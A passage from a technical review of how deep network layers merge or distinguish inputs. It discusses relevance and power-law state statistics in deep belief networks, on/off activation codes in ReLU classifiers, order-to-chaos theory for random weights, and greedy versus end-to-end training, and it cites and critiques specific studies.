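To check whether some of these results had nothing to do with learning, Song and colleagues measured the same network before training, with random weights. Most of its layers either kept nearly all the images apart or merged nearly all of them, for reasons that a later section explains. But the few layers in between also had high relevance and power-law state sizes, so a power law is not a sign that a layer has learned anything. Song and colleagues conclude that learning mainly spreads the layers over the whole range of resolutions.

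The architecture alone doesn't produce this spread either. When the same network was trained on images with randomly shuffled pixels, most layers were again at one extreme or the other, and the layers in between had much lower relevance than the maximum. The digits must therefore have structure at many levels of detail for the network to learn.

To test whether any sensible grouping of digits produces power laws, the researchers grouped the images with k-means, a common clustering algorithm that assigns each image to the nearest of k centres, with k ranging from 4 to 16,384. The cluster sizes did not follow a power law, and the clusters' relevance was well below that of the network's layers. This shows that the power laws are not simply a property of the digits, although k-means is only one of many ways to group images.

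Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with lowercase letters, using 44,800 training images of 16 by 8 pixels and a network that narrowed from 320 to 70 units. Some letters are much more common than others, so matching their frequencies is harder than producing ten digits equally often. The layer with β near 1 again had the highest generation ability, as it did in the other deep, narrowing networks they tried on the digits. These repeated results are stronger evidence than the original result, in which one layer out of ten came first on two measures, possibly partly by chance.

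Deep networks whose layers did not get narrower with depth were poor at generating digits, and so were networks with only one hidden layer. Their state sizes still roughly followed a power law, but their relevance stayed low. In an RBM with 50 hidden units, the power laws also remained under penalties that kept most weights or activations small, although strong penalties lowered both resolution and relevance.

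For the final group of controls, Song and colleagues used labels to train simple classifiers with one hidden layer, and a convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns anywhere in an image. They varied the width of the last hidden layer and rounded its activations to zeros and ones. The sizes of the resulting states followed power laws, and layers with β below 1 had a significant majority-label error.

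This error, however, is computed from the rounded states, whereas a classifier's output layer receives the unrounded activations. If a unit has an activation of 0.6 for a 3 and 0.9 for an 8, rounding both to 1 erases a difference that the output layer can still use. A large majority-label error at β below 1 therefore shows how much the on/off code leaves out, but the classifier may still make few mistakes.

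### Depth, width and position

In the main experiment, each layer is both deeper and narrower than the one before, so we cannot tell whether depth or width causes the merging. Layers 8, 9 and 10 have fewer possible states than there are images, so they have to merge some images regardless of what they have learned. Layer 6 has hundreds of times more possible states than there are images, so its merging must come from the weights. Width still matters there, because a machine with fewer hidden units has fewer ways to distinguish images.

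The letter experiment suggests that no particular width is special. The narrowest layer in that network had 70 units, so the layer with β near 1 had at least 70, compared with 25 for the digits. The right width must depend on the data, the rest of the network, or both.

A layer's position also affects its error. If each layer computes its state from the rounded state below, merged images stay merged, so the majority-label error can only stay the same or rise with depth. As expected, the sixth layer has a lower error than the tenth, and the first three layers have even lower errors. The sixth layer stands out because it has merged many images while rarely merging different digits. Error alone would favour the first layer, so the case for preferring the sixth to shallower layers depends on the generation test.

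Rounding had little effect in the trained RBMs, so it is less of a concern here than in the classifiers or in the comparison with untrained networks.

### Later tests of maximal relevance

Duranthon and colleagues separated the effect of width from that of depth by training RBMs with a single hidden layer of 15 to 70 units. They used the same 60,000 digits, reduced to 144 pixels each, and trained for 300 epochs. Resolution fell during training, and every machine quickly came close to the theoretical maximum of H[s] + H[k] for its resolution. Machines with more hidden units ended up at higher resolutions. Changing the width alone can therefore move a layer along the curve, and a network can come close to maximal relevance without depth.

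This is hard to reconcile with the low relevance Song and colleagues found in networks with one hidden layer. The studies used different image sizes and training settings, which may explain the discrepancy. Either way, the RBM results weaken the case that depth causes high relevance. They don't show whether depth improves generation, because Duranthon and colleagues did not compare label frequencies.

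For machines with up to 24 hidden units, Duranthon and colleagues could calculate the probability of every state exactly instead of estimating it from counts. They found that training widened the spread of the values of −log p(s), as the hypothesis of maximal relevance predicts. During training, periods in which resolution fell alternated with periods in which the machine moved closer to maximal relevance. To follow these changes, they used batches of 1,000 images, which they acknowledge is not ideal for learning.

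Xie and Marsili (2021) came closest to replicating the original experiment in *A random energy approach to deep learning*. They trained networks with the same ten layer sizes for 64 epochs on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing and other articles in ten classes. On both datasets, the layers again covered the range of resolutions evenly, whereas the layers of untrained networks and networks trained on shuffled pixels again gathered at the extremes. This extends one of the main findings to a new kind of image, but Xie and Marsili did not repeat the generation test.

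Xie and Marsili also compared each layer with a random energy model, in which every state has an energy drawn at random from a distribution with an adjustable spread. When the spread is small, the probability is divided among an enormous number of states, but above a critical spread, a few states hold nearly all of it. For each layer, they found the spread at which a random model with the same number of units had the same entropy. This spread was close to the critical value for trained layers and usually far from it for untrained networks and shuffled data. The exception was layers with 100 or more units, where even untrained networks were close to the critical value. Because the match uses only the entropy, this result adds little to the finding that trained layers have intermediate resolutions.

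Another test measured how the relevance of a trained RBM with 22 hidden units changed when the energies of all its states were multiplied by a common factor. Factors above 1 concentrate the probability on the most common states, and factors below 1 spread it out. Relevance was highest when the factor was close to 1, so the trained machine was already close to the maximum relevance that this rescaling could produce.

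Theory and experiment agree less closely on the exact power laws. If a layer has maximal relevance, the slope of the curve of relevance against resolution should predict its β. Marsili and Roudi checked this against the data from the original experiment and found that the prediction was good for layers with β near 1, but too high for shallow layers and too low for deep ones. They describe the agreement as qualitative and warn that both entropies are biased estimates when there are few samples per state. Cubero and colleagues had reported that the states of the best generating layer, the one with β near 1, follow Zipf's law "very accurately", which fits these results.

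Marsili is an author of all these studies, including the original. Marsili and Roudi also cite a group that includes neither of them, Rule and colleagues, who found the same kind of power-law statistics in trained RBMs. That supports the power laws, but they are the weakest part of the evidence, as the results from untrained networks showed.

The most recent work in this line, *Absolute abstraction* (Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues, 2024), moves away from depth as the main explanation. It argues that what a layer discards also depends on how broad its training data are. A layer with a fixed number of units must give up finer distinctions if it has to represent a wider range of things. In the paper's example, a representation of animals on Earth can separate whales from dolphins, but one that covers animals from many planets may have to drop this distinction.

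They turn the idea into a calculation with three steps. The first adds a new, very general feature that is on for half of all cases and unrelated to the existing ones. The second moves some of the probability to the state with no active features, so that the resolution stays the same, and the third drops the most detailed feature. Repeating these steps always leads to the same distribution, the Hierarchical Feature Model:

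p(s) ∝ e^(−g·m)

Here the units are ordered from the most general feature to the most detailed, m is the position of the last active unit, and g is a constant that sets the resolution. With three units and e^g = 2, the state with no active units has a probability of 0.4 and the state with only the first unit active has 0.2. The two states with m = 2 have 0.1 each, and the four with m = 3 have 0.05 each. Each value of m from 1 onwards has a total probability of 0.2, because the number of states doubles as the probability of each state halves. This even spread over state sizes characterises Zipf's law.

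In experiments with deep belief networks and autoencoders, which learn to compress images and reconstruct them, Orientale Caputo and colleagues found that representations came closer to this model in deeper layers and with broader data. Song and colleagues used only digits or only letters in each experiment, so they could not have seen the effect of broader data. The layer at which β reaches 1 may therefore shift when the same network learns from more varied images. Like relevance, though, the model does not take labels into account.

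## On/off codes in trained classifiers: from one code per sample to one code per class

The deep belief network learned without labels, and its deepest layer often gave different digits the same state. In a classifier trained with labels, each misclassified training image pushes the weights towards separating its class from the others. Several groups have also counted states in these classifiers, mostly in ReLU networks, to see how training with labels affects the layers.

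### How a ReLU layer gives each sample a code

A ReLU unit outputs zero unless its weighted sum is positive, so for any image it is either on or off. A layer with outputs 2.3, 0 and 0.7, for example, has the on/off code 101. The code leaves out the sizes 2.3 and 0.7, but the next layer still receives them.

Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020), in *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*, treat each unit as a small classifier that is on for some images and off for the rest. In their view, a network combines two systems, a discrete one made of the units' on/off codes and a continuous one made of the sizes of their activations.

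Davel and colleagues found that almost every training image had its own code in the early layers, while in the deeper layers most images of a class shared one code. They saw the same pattern in many architectures and on two datasets.

### Counting codes at every depth

Mouton and Davel (2022), in *Exploring Layerwise Decision Making in DNNs*, confirmed this with their own networks and also looked for codes shared by different classes. They used 55,000 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and trained networks with 1 to 10 hidden layers. Every hidden layer in a network had the same width, either 100 or 20 units for MNIST and either 100 or 40 for Fashion-MNIST. This separated the effect of depth from that of width, unlike in the deep belief network, whose layers narrowed with depth. Every network reached 100% training accuracy. Test accuracy was about 98% for the 100-unit MNIST networks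 and 88 to 89% for the 100-unit Fashion-MNIST networks, and a few percentage points lower for the narrower networks.

They also built a decision tree from each layer's codes. A decision tree classifies by a series of yes-or-no questions, here of the form "is unit 66 on?". The table gives averages over three networks trained to classify digits, each with ten hidden layers of 100 units.

| Layer | Different codes | Codes with at least 1,000 images | Questions in the tree | Tree's test accuracy |
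|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 0 | 4,682 | 89.6% |
| 2 | 52,265 | 0 | 1,341 | 95.7% |
| 3 | 26,357 | 0 | 184 | 97.5% |
| 4 | 5,236 | 10 | 33 | 97.8% |
| 5 | 900 | 14 | 14 | 97.9% |
| 6 | 342 | 17 | 10 | 97.8% |
| 8 | 138 | 17 | 9 | 97.9% |
| 10 | 196 | 15 | 9 | 97.8% |

The first layer gives almost every image its own code. Its codes have a resolution of about 15.7 bits, practically the maximum for 55,000 images. The number of distinct codes then falls steeply in later layers. A shortage of possible codes cannot explain this fall, because each layer has 100 units, which could form about 10³⁰ codes.

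Mouton and Davel describe the end result as one or two codes per class. This is true of most images, but layer 8 still has 138 codes in total. Of these, 17 have at least 1,000 images each, 8 have between 100 and 999, and 113 have fewer than 100. The 121 smaller codes, which belong to small groups of less typical images, can therefore hold at most about 19,000 images in total, which leaves at least 35,000 for the 17 large ones.

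In the digit networks of width 100, no two images of different classes shared a code in any layer. This is unsurprising in the first layer, where nearly every code belongs to a single image, but in layer 8 only 138 codes cover 55,000 images. If the codes were unrelated to the labels, a group of 1,000 images would almost certainly contain all ten digits. Judged by its codes alone, layer 8 therefore merges images selectively.

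It is less clear how much of the merging comes from training, because Mouton and Davel give no counts for untrained networks, and random weights can also make deep layers merge images. But there is no reason to expect random weights to keep the classes apart, so the purity of the large codes is better evidence of learning than the drop in the total number of codes.

The codes of the first and last layers both determine the training labels completely, but the class is much easier to read from the last layer's codes. A decision tree needs thousands of questions to reproduce the training labels from the first layer's codes, and it gets only 89.6% of new images right. From layer 7 onwards, a tree needs only nine questions, the fewest that can separate ten classes. The 196 codes of the last layer must therefore differ mainly in units that the tree can ignore.

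A tree can also classify a new image whose code no training image had, because it tests individual units instead of looking up the whole code. This is how a tree can reach 89.6% accuracy from the first layer's codes even though almost none of them repeat.

### Why mixed codes can become rarer with depth

The first layers of the 20-unit digit networks and the 40-unit clothing networks had far fewer codes than those of the wide networks, and many of the codes were mixed. Twenty units can form about a million codes, enough for every image to have its own, but the images used only a small fraction of them. The number of mixed codes fell with depth, and very few remained in the last layers. In the 100-unit clothing networks, the first layer had a few mixed codes, and the layers from the third on had almost none.

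The number of mixed codes can fall without fewer images being affected, because the total number of codes may be falling too. The trees' training accuracy can be used to check this. Mouton and Davel labelled every code with its most common class and let the tree grow until it reproduced these labels, so its training accuracy is 1 minus the majority-label error. In the narrow networks, this accuracy rose steadily with depth, so the error fell.

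Many of the mixed codes involved odd-looking images. In the fifth layer of a 20-unit digit network, four unusual 5s had the same code as 3,221 ordinary 3s. In the corresponding layer of a clothing network, one shirt shared a code with 2,189 pairs of trousers. Some groups were smaller, such as one strange 7 with 45 images of 1s, and others consisted only of unusual images, such as two 2s and two 3s. Mouton and Davel found these cases by looking at the images, and note that many others were harder to sort into types.

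If we had only the codes of that fifth layer, we would label the four 5s as 3s. The network itself labelled them correctly, since its training accuracy was 100%. The layer's activations still distinguished these 5s from the 3s, so this is consistent with the data processing inequality, which says that a later layer cannot restore a lost difference. Suppose a 3 produces the activations 2 and 1 in a layer with two units, and a 5 produces 1 and 2. Both units are on for both images, so both images have the code 11. If a unit in the next layer subtracts the second activation from the first, its sum is 1 for the 3 and −1 for the 5. That unit is on for the 3 and off for the 5, so the two images now have different codes.

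The inequality applies to everything a layer passes on. Let T1 and T2 be the full representations in two successive layers and C1 and C2 their codes. C1 and C2 can both be computed from T1, so neither can contain more information about the label than T1 does. But C2 cannot in general be computed from C1, so nothing stops C2 from containing more information about the label than C1:

I(Y;C1) ≤ I(Y;T1) and I(Y;C2) ≤ I(Y;T2) ≤ I(Y;T1)

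We can see the same effect in the table, where the number of codes rises from 138 in layer 8 to 196 in layer 10. Some images that share a code in layer 8 must therefore still have different activations. If all images with the same code had identical activations, later layers would treat them identically, and the number of codes could not rise.

This also limits what we can infer from the counts about lost information. A ReLU layer erases how far below zero the sums of its inactive units were, but it keeps the sizes of the positive activations, which may be enough to tell every image apart. We therefore cannot conclude from a shared on/off code that a layer has merged images in the strict sense of giving them the same representation.

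### Why almost every image still has a unique pattern

He, Lei and colleagues (2021) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*. They found that almost every training image has a unique pattern of active units, and compared trained networks to hash functions, which assign short codes to data. Their measure is the redundancy ratio, (n − m)/n, where n is the number of images and m the number of different patterns. It was close to zero in nearly all their networks, which included simple networks and several kinds of convolutional network, trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

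The two findings agree once we distinguish between the code of one layer and the pattern of the whole network. *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits* (Snyder and Vishwanath, 2019) calls these the layer state and the network state. The network state is the list of all the layer states, so two images share it only if they have the same code in every layer. If the first layer gives two images different codes, their network states differ, even if every later layer gives them the same code.

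In the ten-layer digit networks, the first layer has 54,739 codes for 55,000 images, so the whole network has at least that many patterns and a redundancy ratio of at most 0.5%. For layer 8 alone, the ratio is 99.7%. The same network can be described as giving nearly every image a unique pattern, if we count all layers together, or as sorting the digits into a few large groups, if we count only layer 8.

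He and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers of 40 units on CIFAR-10. They found that the first layer's redundancy ratio was almost always zero and that the ratio rose from layer to layer. The ratio fell again when they combined the codes of several layers. Simple classifiers worked better on the codes of higher layers, and they worked about as well on the last layer's code as on the pattern of the whole network.

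Even an untrained network gave almost every MNIST image its own pattern, so unique patterns are not a sign of learning. Width matters more than training. In networks with one hidden layer, the redundancy ratio was close to 1 for the narrowest layers and fell to nearly zero as the layers became wider. The ratio also depends on the kind of image, and was above 0.8 for random pixels fed to networks trained on digits.

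On CIFAR-10, the redundancy ratio of the whole network fell during training, and the ratios of individual layers behaved similarly. By this measure, training made the codes within a layer more distinct rather than steadily merging them, although samples still shared codes more often in deeper layers than in shallow ones.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that the average number of patterns in an untrained network is at most the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, however deep the network is. For 1,000 units and two inputs, this limit is a million patterns, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ that the units could form in principle. For images with 784 pixels as inputs, the limit is far too high to prevent 55,000 images from having different patterns.

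A network can also have many patterns and still draw a simple boundary between classes. Snyder and Vishwanath trained networks on points in a plane and plotted the lines at which each unit switches on or off. Larger networks had more of these lines, but many of the extra ones ran parallel to the boundary between the classes. These parallel lines divided the points into more patterns without bending the boundary.

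### A hidden layer with the entropy of the labels

Hintze and Adami report the neatest example of one code per class in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, where they looked for the units that pass on the information a network uses to recognise each digit. Their network had one hidden layer of 20 tanh units and an accuracy of about 96%. They sorted each unit's activations into two clusters, labelled zero and one, and measured the entropy of the resulting 20-bit codes over the MNIST images. The entropy was the 3.319 bits mentioned earlier, almost exactly log₂ 10.

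They also clustered the original activations, without converting them to one-bit codes. The best number of clusters was 10 or close to it, and a plot of the activations showed groups that corresponded to the digits. This supports, independently of the one-bit codes, the idea that the layer places images of the same digit close together.

The entropy is harder to accept because it allows almost no exceptions. If every digit had a typical code but each unit independently took the wrong value for 1% of the images, about 18% of the images would have an unusual code, and the entropy would be about 4.9 bits instead of 3.3. To get 3.319 bits with one code per digit, all 20 units would have to be almost perfectly consistent, even though the network misclassifies about one image in 25. The result also fits poorly with the many mixed codes that Mouton and Davel found in first layers of the same width.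 They used ReLU instead of tanh and a fixed threshold of zero instead of clusters, but it is not obvious that these differences could explain so large a gap.

A classifier can work without merging images in its hidden layers, because the output layer can merge them by itself. The wide digit networks, even those with a single hidden layer, gave nearly every training image its own code and still labelled all of them correctly. Hintze and Adami argue that the entropy is low because a trained network's hidden layer should have about the same entropy as its output, but these networks contradict that as a general rule.

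### What one-bit codes leave out

In *On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested how much networks depend on the sizes of activations. They replaced the activations of one layer at a time with on/off values, multiplied by a constant to keep the overall scale the same, and did not retrain the network. In convolutional networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed close to normal when they replaced the activations of the last convolutional layer, but dropped when they replaced those of layers in the middle.

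Despite the drop, the middle layers' codes may still contain information about the class. Decision trees fitted to these codes could classify digits almost as well as the full network. In the replacement test, however, the later layers still had weights learned for activations of varying size, so Jung and colleagues treat their accuracies as a lower limit on the information in the codes. Together, the two experiments suggest that middle-layer codes can identify the class, but that the network also uses the sizes of the activations to do so.

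In *The Sign Code* (2026), Göring, Zhang and colleagues extended the question beyond ReLU by splitting every activation into a sign and a size. For ReLU units, the signs are the on/off code, with −1 for "off". The same split works for tanh and for SiLU and GELU, two smooth relatives of ReLU. The researchers trained 540 image classifiers, including networks with skip connections and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They then classified each test image by a majority vote among the training images whose last-layer codes differed from its own in the fewest places. This was about as accurate as the network itself when the network was wide and deep, but clearly less accurate when it was narrow or shallow.

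Their explanation starts from the score that the output layer gives to class c, a weighted sum over the d units of the last hidden layer. If S_j is the sign of unit j, M_j its size and μ_j its average size when it has that sign, the score splits into two parts:

f_c = [Σ_j w_cj S_j μ_j + b_c] + Σ_j w_cj S_j (M_j − μ_j)

The first part depends only on the code, and the second contains everything the code leaves out. If most units favour the correct class, that class's lead in the first part grows in proportion to the width d. Some deviations in the second part are positive and others negative, so their sum grows only about as fast as √d. The ratio of the lead to the summed deviations would then be four times as high in a layer 16 times as wide. But width alone is not enough, because in networks with one hidden layer, the units agreed too little on the class for the first part to dominate,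 even with 4,096 units.

This result concerns similar codes, but a count of states treats any two codes that differ as unrelated. A layer can therefore group images by class, in the sense that matters for this classifier, without giving any two of them the same code. Göring and colleagues also note that the full network can give different labels to images with identical codes, because the sizes of the activations can change the label.

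They then changed the signs and sizes directly. Reversing 20% of the signs in every layer reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of guessing. When they replaced all sizes with random numbers, the networks with skip connections had 93 to 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Simple feed-forward networks, tested on photographs of house numbers, lost about 2 percentage points with tanh but 32 to 36 with the other three activation functions.

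The comparison favours the signs because the researchers let errors spread from layer to layer after reversing signs, but restored the correct code in every layer after replacing sizes, using a copy saved from a normal run. They did this to separate the two effects, but a network has to compute each layer's code from the sizes in the layer before. The test therefore shows that the sizes add little once the correct codes are given, but not that a network could compute those codes without the sizes.

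In another experiment, they trained networks on the house numbers with a penalty on similar activity patterns for images of the same class. Training accuracy still reached 97%, but test accuracy fell to about 40%, compared with about 83% for a normal network of the same size. They conclude that networks need similar codes within a class to generalise. But the penalty discourages any unit from being on for many images of the same class, including units that detect what those images have in common. Test accuracy could fall for that reason even if similar codes were only a by-product of shared features.

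## What makes a layer merge too little or too much

A layer merges too little if nearly every sample keeps its own state, as in the first three layers of the deep belief network, and too much if samples with different labels share a state, as in that network's tenth layer. The number of units, the initial weights and the training method all influence which failure occurs.

### Width limits the number of states

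A layer of n on/off units has at most 2ⁿ states, so its resolution is at most n bits. To separate C equally common classes, the states must carry log₂ C bits about the label, so n must be at least log₂ C. Ten equally common digits require about 3.32 bits, so three units are too few, though four can be enough. Three units have only eight states, each with one majority label, so at least two digits are always misclassified and the majority-label error is at least 20%.

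| Units | Possible states | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 classes |
| 4 | 16 | 10 classes |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,000 classes |
| 16 | 65,536 | a separate state for each of 60,000 images |

These minimum widths assume that the layer uses its states perfectly. If 16 units gave each of 60,000 images a random code, only about 39,000 different codes would occur. The layer would need 31 units to bring the expected number of image pairs with the same code below one.

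A layer that meets the bound may still merge the wrong samples. Suppose four units respond to slant, thickness, size and position, and each is on for a random half of the images of every digit. The layer has 16 equally common states and a resolution of 4 bits, more than the 3.32 bits needed to tell ten digits apart. But every state contains all ten digits in equal proportions, so the majority-label error is 90%. The weights determine which distinctions a layer makes, within the number its width allows.

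### Random weights: the ordered and chaotic phases

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, calculated how an untrained, fully connected network with random weights changes the similarity between two inputs. They drew each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of units in the previous layer, and each bias from a normal distribution with variance σ_b².

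In very wide layers, two numbers describe what happens. One is q, the average squared size of the units' weighted sums. It settles at a fixed value q* within about four layers. The other is c, the correlation between the sums that two inputs produce, which is 1 for identical inputs and 0 for unrelated ones. Once q has settled, each layer changes c according to this map:

c_next = (1/q*) · [σ_w² ∫∫ Dz₁ Dz₂ φ(u₁) φ(u₂) + σ_b²]

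u₁ = √q* · z₁ and u₂ = √q* · (c·z₁ + √(1 − c²)·z₂)

φ is the nonlinear function, and the integrals average over two independent bell-curve variables, z₁ and z₂. We take two sums with correlation c, apply φ to both, and average the product. The term σ_b² raises the correlation because both inputs receive the same biases.

Identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 always maps to itself. What happens to nearly identical inputs depends on the slope of the map at that point:

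χ₁ = σ_w² ∫ Dz [φ′(√q* · z)]²

The squared distance between the two lists of sums is proportional to 1 − c. While 1 − c is small, each layer multiplies it by about χ₁.

If χ₁ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, and all inputs converge. With χ₁ = 0.8, two images with a correlation c of 0.9 have a correlation of about 0.999 after 20 layers. If χ₁ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, and nearby inputs move apart. With χ₁ = 1.5, if 1 − c starts at 0.0001, it grows nearly 60-fold in ten layers. The growth stops when c reaches a value c* below 1, which is the same for every pair of different inputs.

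Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, calculated how deep a network can be before it loses this information. The correlation approaches its final value exponentially:

|c_l − c*| ≈ e^(−l/ξ)

where l is the layer and ξ is a depth scale. In the ordered phase, ξ = −1/ln χ₁, which is about 4.5 layers for χ₁ = 0.8 and 19.5 layers for χ₁ = 0.95. It becomes infinite at χ₁ = 1, the boundary between the phases. At depths of many times ξ, the correlation is practically the same for every pair, so it no longer shows which inputs were similar. In the ordered phase, the differences themselves also shrink until noise or rounding hides them, and the inputs cannot be told apart.

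The researchers tested this by training networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks could learn if their depth was below about 6ξ, which is about 27 layers when χ₁ = 0.8. The limit was similar for both datasets and did not depend on the training time or the optimiser. One reason for the limit is that χ₁ also governs the gradients, which are used to adjust the weights. Gradients shrink as they pass back through an ordered network and grow in a chaotic one.

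Dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, removes the boundary between the phases because even two copies of the same image then produce different activations. Dropping just 1% of activations made networks deeper than about 100 layers untrainable.

Neither phase is selective, because the map depends on the correlation between inputs and not on their labels. An ordered network draws a 3 and an 8 together as fast as two 3s with the same correlation. A chaotic network makes two nearly identical 3s as different as a 3 and an 8. At the boundary, both relevant and irrelevant differences survive for many layers. The networks that Schoenholz and colleagues managed to train all reached 100% training accuracy, but their test accuracy was 98% on MNIST and only 55% on CIFAR-10.

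The theory may also explain why the untrained deep belief network had so few layers between the two extremes. The probability that one of its units switches on is an S-shaped function of the unit's weighted input, with a slope of at most 1/4, so χ₁ is at most σ_w²/16. Suppose σ_w is 1, there are no biases, each layer passes on its units' probabilities, and two images start with a correlation of 0.6. On average, their on/off codes then differ in about 150 of the 500 units in the first layer, 28 of the 250 in the second and 3 of the 120 in the third. The codes are usually identical in the fourth layer. Most pairs of images therefore merge at about the same depth.

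### Training one layer at a time

If random weights are not selective, training has to make them selective. End-to-end training propagates the output error back through all the layers and changes every weight according to its effect on that error. Greedy layer-wise training trains each layer on its own objective, then fixes that layer's weights while it trains the next.

The deep belief network learned greedily and without labels, so nothing discouraged its layers from merging different digits. This mattered less when researchers used such training only to find good starting weights, because end-to-end training with labels could then correct those weights. According to *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (2018), greedy training without labels was an effective starting point, but greedy training with labels was not, given the techniques of the time.

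Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, tested whether wider layers make up for the lack of feedback from later layers. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 without labels. The objective rewarded a network for giving matching outputs to two altered copies of the same photograph and discouraged its output units from duplicating each other. They then classified each test image by its nearest neighbours in the network's representation.

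In a network with four layers, making every layer 32 times as wide raised accuracy by 14.8 percentage points with greedy training and by 8.0 points with end-to-end training. End-to-end training was more accurate in narrow networks, the two were almost equal at 16 times the basic width, and greedy training was more accurate at 32 times. This order was the same in all three runs. With eight layers and 16 times the basic width, greedy training came close to end-to-end training but did not overtake it.

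The reversal happened partly because the end-to-end networks lost accuracy late in training. In one run, the end-to-end network's accuracy peaked at 77.4% and ended at 75.4%, while the greedy network reached 78.3% and stayed near that level. The widest end-to-end network also had a lower loss on the training objective despite its lower accuracy, so the objective was an imperfect proxy for accuracy. Even so, the large gain from width fits the researchers' hypothesis that a narrow layer trained by itself discards details that later layers need, while a wide layer has room to keep them.

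### Why early separation of classes can destroy detail

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning* that giving each layer the labels can make its merging less selective. They divided a 32-layer network with skip connections into modules, attached a classifier to each, and trained every module only to reduce its own classifier's error on CIFAR-10.

| Separately trained modules | Test error |
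|---|---|
| 1 (end-to-end) | 7.37% |
| 2 | 10.30% |
| 4 | 16.07% |
| 8 | 21.19% |
| 16 | 24.59% |

The early modules separated the classes much better than the corresponding layers of the end-to-end network. But later modules added little separation, while the end-to-end network kept improving and eventually separated the classes better.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues estimated how much information each layer kept. For each layer, they trained one network to reconstruct the image from the layer's activations and another to predict the image's label from them. In the end-to-end network, information about the image fell gradually, but information about the label stayed the same. In the greedily trained networks, both fell within the first few modules.

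An early module has only a few layers, so it can use only simple features. For example, if most photographs of ships have a blue background, the module can reduce its error by detecting blue. It may drop faint edges that do not help it, even though a later layer could assemble them into the outline of a ship. The end-to-end network keeps such edges because the later layers' errors depend on them.

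These estimates measure what a trained network can extract from the activations, so information that appears to be missing may still be there. But another experiment supports the explanation. When Wang and colleagues also trained each module to keep enough detail to reconstruct the image, accuracy came close to that of end-to-end training. Accuracy dropped considerably as the weight of this objective approached zero.

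In *Why Layer-Wise Learning is Hard to Scale-up and a Possible Solution*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2020) instead blame shallow layers, which cannot yet separate the classes as well as training on the labels requires. When they extended VGG16, a standard convolutional network, from 13 to 28 convolutional layers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.2% to 84.3% with layer-wise training, but only from 92.0% to 90.7% with end-to-end training. In another design, layer-wise accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 95.1% as the number of convolutional layers rose from 6 to 18, so depth alone does not make layer-wise training fail. The two explanations are compatible, since a module that has to separate classes too early may do so by dropping detail.

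### How later layers correct earlier ones

End-to-end training also lets later layers improve the features that earlier layers have already learned. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, illustrate this with a network that has to learn the function

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1·(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

The ideal first stage learns x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, and the second stage uses it to build the squared term. But a first stage trained alone tries to account for the whole function, including the part it is too simple to represent. Its best fit might be

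(x₁² + √0.1·x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴

which mixes x₃ into a feature that should not contain it. If its weights then stay fixed, every later stage has to build on the wrong feature. If both stages train together, the second gradually learns the squared term. The remaining error no longer contains that term, so the first stage has no reason to imitate it, and x₃ disappears from its feature.

They observed something similar in AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers. They trained only the first layer for 80 epochs, until its features stopped improving. When they then trained all the layers together, the first layer's features improved again.

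Their theorem shows that a variant of the usual training procedure can efficiently learn certain functions of this layered kind. It applies to networks whose units square their weighted sums, and it requires the depth to grow much more slowly than log log d, where d is the number of inputs. For a million inputs, log log d is only about 2.6. They do not believe layer-wise training can learn these functions, but they do not prove that it must fail.

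*Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) argues for the opposite view. In its experiments, networks trained end to end converged from the shallow layers to the deep ones, which the paper interprets as implicit layer-wise training. But the AlexNet experiment suggests that a layer can converge first and still depend on errors sent back from later layers for its final features.

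### When gradients do not reveal the difference

Later layers can correct earlier ones only if there is a useful error signal. In *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) constructed a problem in which this signal is missing. They start with the numbers from 0 to 1, remove the middle third, then remove the middle third of each remaining interval, and so on. After n rounds, 2ⁿ short intervals remain. Points inside these intervals have one label, and points in the gaps have the other.

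A deep ReLU network can solve this problem by merging. Each block of layers folds the two halves of the pattern onto each other, so the next block can process both at once. For 20 rounds, about 41 layers of ten units each are enough. A network with one hidden layer would need about a million units, because each unit adds only one bend to the output.

Whether gradient training finds the deep solution depends on which gaps contain the points. If many are in the large gaps from the early rounds, even a shallow network can classify those points, and training can improve on that partial solution. If all are in the smallest gaps, the random initial network almost certainly has no bend in any of the tiny intervals that contain both labels. Its output is then a straight line on each of these intervals, and the two labels' effects on the gradient cancel out. The error stays at 50%, even though the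 network has enough layers and units to solve the problem.

For five layers of 100 units and a 99% probability of failure, the theorem requires about 42 rounds. The intervals are then around 10⁻²⁰ wide, too narrow for ordinary computer arithmetic to resolve near 1. The theorem also assumes initial weights so small that each layer at least halves any difference between inputs. But Malach and Shalev-Shwartz saw a milder version of the effect in two-dimensional experiments with only five rounds. Five-layer networks made almost no errors when the points were spread evenly over large and small gaps, and accuracy dropped sharply as more of the points fell in the small gaps. Wide networks did not show this effect on a pattern based on triangles.

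They conjecture that if shallow networks do hardly better than guessing on a problem, gradient-based training of deep networks will also fail. On ordinary photographs, shallow networks do much better than guessing. Allen-Zhu and Li report that a network with two hidden layers can classify more than 75% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and that going from seven layers to eight adds less than 1 percentage point to accuracy.

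### Learning to copy from a single example

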